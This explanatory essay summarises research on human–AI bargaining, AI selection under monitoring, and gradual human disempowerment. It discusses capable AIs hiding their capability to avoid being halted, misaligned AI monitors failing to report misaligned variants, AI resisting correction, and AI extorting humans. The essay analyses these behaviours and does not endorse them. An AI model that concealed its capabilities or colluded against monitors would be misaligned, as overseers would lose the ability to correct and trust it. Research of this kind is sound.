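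When s is 10, a is 0.1. Suppose b is 0.2. If the AI gives people a fifth of the resources, it keeps four fifths and uses them at full productivity, producing 80% of the maximum. If it keeps everything and does without people, it produces a fraction θ of the maximum, so it gains from people only if θ is below 0.8. If θ is 0.7, any human share from 0.2 up to just under 0.3 benefits both sides. If θ is 0.85, the AI produces more without people.

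The condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. Doubling its capability doubles what it produces both with people and without them, so the comparison stays the same. An AI at any level of capability could therefore be a good partner if it still needed people, but not if it needed nobody.

People may not get a share that is good for both sides, even when one exists. In the example they would, even with very little bargaining power, because the AI has to give them a fifth to keep them working and they need only a tenth to be no worse off. If sustaining their labour took only a twentieth, a share good for both sides would exist whenever θ is below 0.9. But an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer little more than a twentieth, giving people a payoff of about 0.39. They would accept because a breakdown would leave them with 0.32.

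Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of the model's settings. A good share existed in 62% of them, but bargaining without any alignment produced one in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities. In a separate scenario where capability rises, people fell below their earlier payoff once θ reached about a third, although a good share existed until θ reached two thirds.

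People also have leverage if they can damage what the AI produces. Once the AI is fully independent, the damage they can threaten has to exceed the share of output they need, which here is a tenth. Being able to destroy 20 units is enough against an AI that produces 100, but not against one that produces 1,000. Mohseni doesn't count a relationship that rests on this threat alone as mutualism, because the AI would do better without people.

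Mohseni doesn't discuss commensalism, but in this model it would be the boundary case, where people receive exactly a tenth and end up no better or worse off. A slightly larger share would make the relationship mutualistic, while a slightly smaller one would leave people worse off than before. However, the payoff measures resources, and commensalism as defined here concerns control and skill, so people could end up no worse off in the model and still have lost the ability to direct anything.

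### How much an AI would have to care

Once the AI is fully independent, every unit it leaves to people reduces its own output, so it will keep them level only if it cares about them. In the model, alignment is the weight the AI gives to the human payoff, from 0 to 1, with the rest going to its own goal. If κ is the AI's output per unit of resources, the alignment required is at least

κa / (κa + 0.63)

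When a is 0.1, the requirement is 0.61 for a κ of 10, 0.94 for a κ of 100 and 0.99 for a κ of 1,000. The individual numbers mean little because they depend on the units for the two payoffs, but in any fixed units the requirement approaches 1 as κ grows.

It does so only under what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as AI becomes more capable, extra resources become ever more valuable to it compared with their value to people. If the AI's goal can be satisfied, the requirement stays below some limit. The same is true if AI makes resources in human hands more productive at the same rate as its own. With s equal to κ, for example, even an AI with all the bargaining power would need an alignment of only about 0.73. Mohseni doubts that the two rates could stay equal indefinitely, because technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point.

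A further result concerns who is in charge. Suppose people value being able to correct the AI so much that no amount of consumption would make up for losing that ability. Some alignment is then necessary even if the AI's goal is easy to satisfy, because correction can stop the AI from pursuing that goal. The more effective correction is, the more the AI has to care about people to accept it.

While people still have leverage, they could use it to halt the move to more independent AI. But if they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, every highly capable AI has a reason to hide its capability, including an aligned one that expects to do good. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, and recommends securing binding commitments about future terms before AI's bargaining power grows. The commitments need to be binding because a promise alone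 isn't credible from an AI that expects to be much stronger later.

### Selection among AI systems

So far we have treated the AI as a single party, but developers routinely copy, modify and retire AI systems. Mohseni assumes that variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Under that assumption, an aligned variant that leaves a tenth of its resources to people spreads more slowly than a misaligned one that leaves nothing, unless the misaligned one faces an expected penalty of at least the same size.

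If monitors catch 30% of misaligned variants and take half the resources of each one caught, the expected penalty is 0.15, and the aligned variants are not displaced. If detection falls to 15%, the penalty is 0.075 and the misaligned variants take over. If the monitors are also AI systems, misaligned ones may not report anything. If detection starts at 30% and falls as misaligned variants spread among the monitors, those variants take over once they make up more than a third of the population.

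The assumption about growth doesn't fit today's AI systems very well, because they don't own the resources they use and companies decide which ones to run. Mohseni counts those decisions as penalties and compares them to domestication. The result still points to a risk, because companies' own choices would favour misalignment if they kept whichever systems earned most and a system earned more by giving less weight to people's interests.

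### Gradual disempowerment

Smith expects governments to step in before AI prices people out of energy and food. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, because governments may also need people less. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. Their argument doesn't require an AI that bargains or seeks power.

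In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People mostly produce things for other people. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, which would reduce people's influence over what firms produce. Competition would also push firms to delegate decisions to AI.

States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and a government that treats people badly enough risks a revolt. Rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that got most of its income from taxes on AI companies and used AI for policing might also be less responsive to its citizens.

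Ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities, which has limited how harmful culture could become. If AI systems could create ideas and spread them among themselves, harmful ideas would no longer depend on people to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if one of these systems stays healthy, it won't necessarily correct the others, because influence can work in either direction. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government supports people who no longer earn wages, they depend on it more while it depends on them less.

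Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but have little say in what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment would not be commensal even if people were comfortable, because they would have lost control. It would also be harder to notice, since economic growth might hide it.

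### Critics of the argument

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, questions whether all of humanity would lose power this way. He argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if AIs do earn wages, people can tax them. People with money would still decide which cultural products succeed. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would have strong reasons to avoid losing control, could ask truthful AI advisers for warning, and would be few enough to coordinate. Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the argument depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of these.

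Davidson also asks whether handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad, since an aligned AI might make better ones. But he describes a route to general disempowerment that he found more convincing than he expected. In this scenario, many companies compete to sell slightly misaligned AI, and customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down the risks.

Davidson makes a good objection to the claim that everybody would lose power, but it offers little comfort to most people because, as he says himself, only a small fraction own enough capital to live on. Ownership also protects people only while a state enforces it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the state to be among the institutions that stop needing people.

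A different criticism is that people would fight back. *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict, organised opposition and changes of attitude. People react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by expecting it to fail. This could cause sudden reversals instead of a smooth decline. The mathematicians' declaration is a small example of this, though OpenAI released hundreds more results within a month of it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect companies' growing wealth to weaken it. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a less predictable future, but not necessarily one in which people keep control.

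Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more hopeful about institutions. In Chakraborty's simulations, mutualism is stable under suitable governance, but too little or too much governance can lead to domination or hold back development. This doesn't contradict Mohseni, because the equations assume that people and AI each supply something the other wants. Mohseni asks what happens when that stops being true, and who would then enforce the rules. If the enforcer is another AI, the outcome depends on whether that AI cares about people.

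### If AI needs nothing and takes nothing

Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that as people become less important, harming them becomes easier, but there is also less reason to do it. Few people today find hunter-gatherers in the way of their plans, though they might if hunter-gatherers ran the major governments. Barnett proposes giving AI systems rights, such as owning property and making contracts, so that they can pursue their goals openly instead of through deception or rebellion.

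AI might harm people without meaning to, as people harm wild animals by clearing forests. Barnett thinks this is unlikely for three reasons. People can negotiate and make agreements. AI systems may adopt norms that protect weaker parties, because more advanced systems will one day overtake them too. And people may enhance their own abilities.

In the discussion below the post, Steven Byrnes objected that if AI systems don't care about people, a negotiated settlement can amount to extortion. As people weaken, the AI systems lose less by carrying out the threat, so the terms get worse for people. Barnett answered that people would probably be no worse off than if AI had never existed, because the economy would gain so much. But a larger economy doesn't guarantee people any particular share of it, and Mohseni's model shows how people can lose even when bargaining creates gains.

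Mohseni accepts Barnett's conclusion in one case, where the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have. People then lose nothing if bargaining fails, and the two sides coexist without benefiting or harming each other. This requires an AI that doesn't want people's land, energy or materials, which is unlikely if its goals are insatiable. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) also questions whether preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal.

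### If AI remains a tool

If an AI had no goals of its own, it wouldn't bargain with anybody, and LeCun would be right that it stays subordinate. But it might be subordinate to only a few people. The other party in Mohseni's model would then be whoever controls the AI, and alignment would mean how much those people care about everyone else.

An AI or an owner that depends on human work may still not need any particular group of people. A group has leverage only if nobody else can replace it. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would get if negotiations broke down.

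Mohseni gives an example in which an elite 5% of people control something the AI needs, such as computing. The elite stay above their earlier payoff without any alignment until the AI is 92% independent. The other 95% need an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when the AI is only 50% independent. This gap comes from assuming that the majority have less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. If they matched the elite in both respects, they would need no alignment at 50% independence. Workers or countries that jointly controlled an essential input could therefore keep some leverage, but only while the AI or its owners still needed that input.
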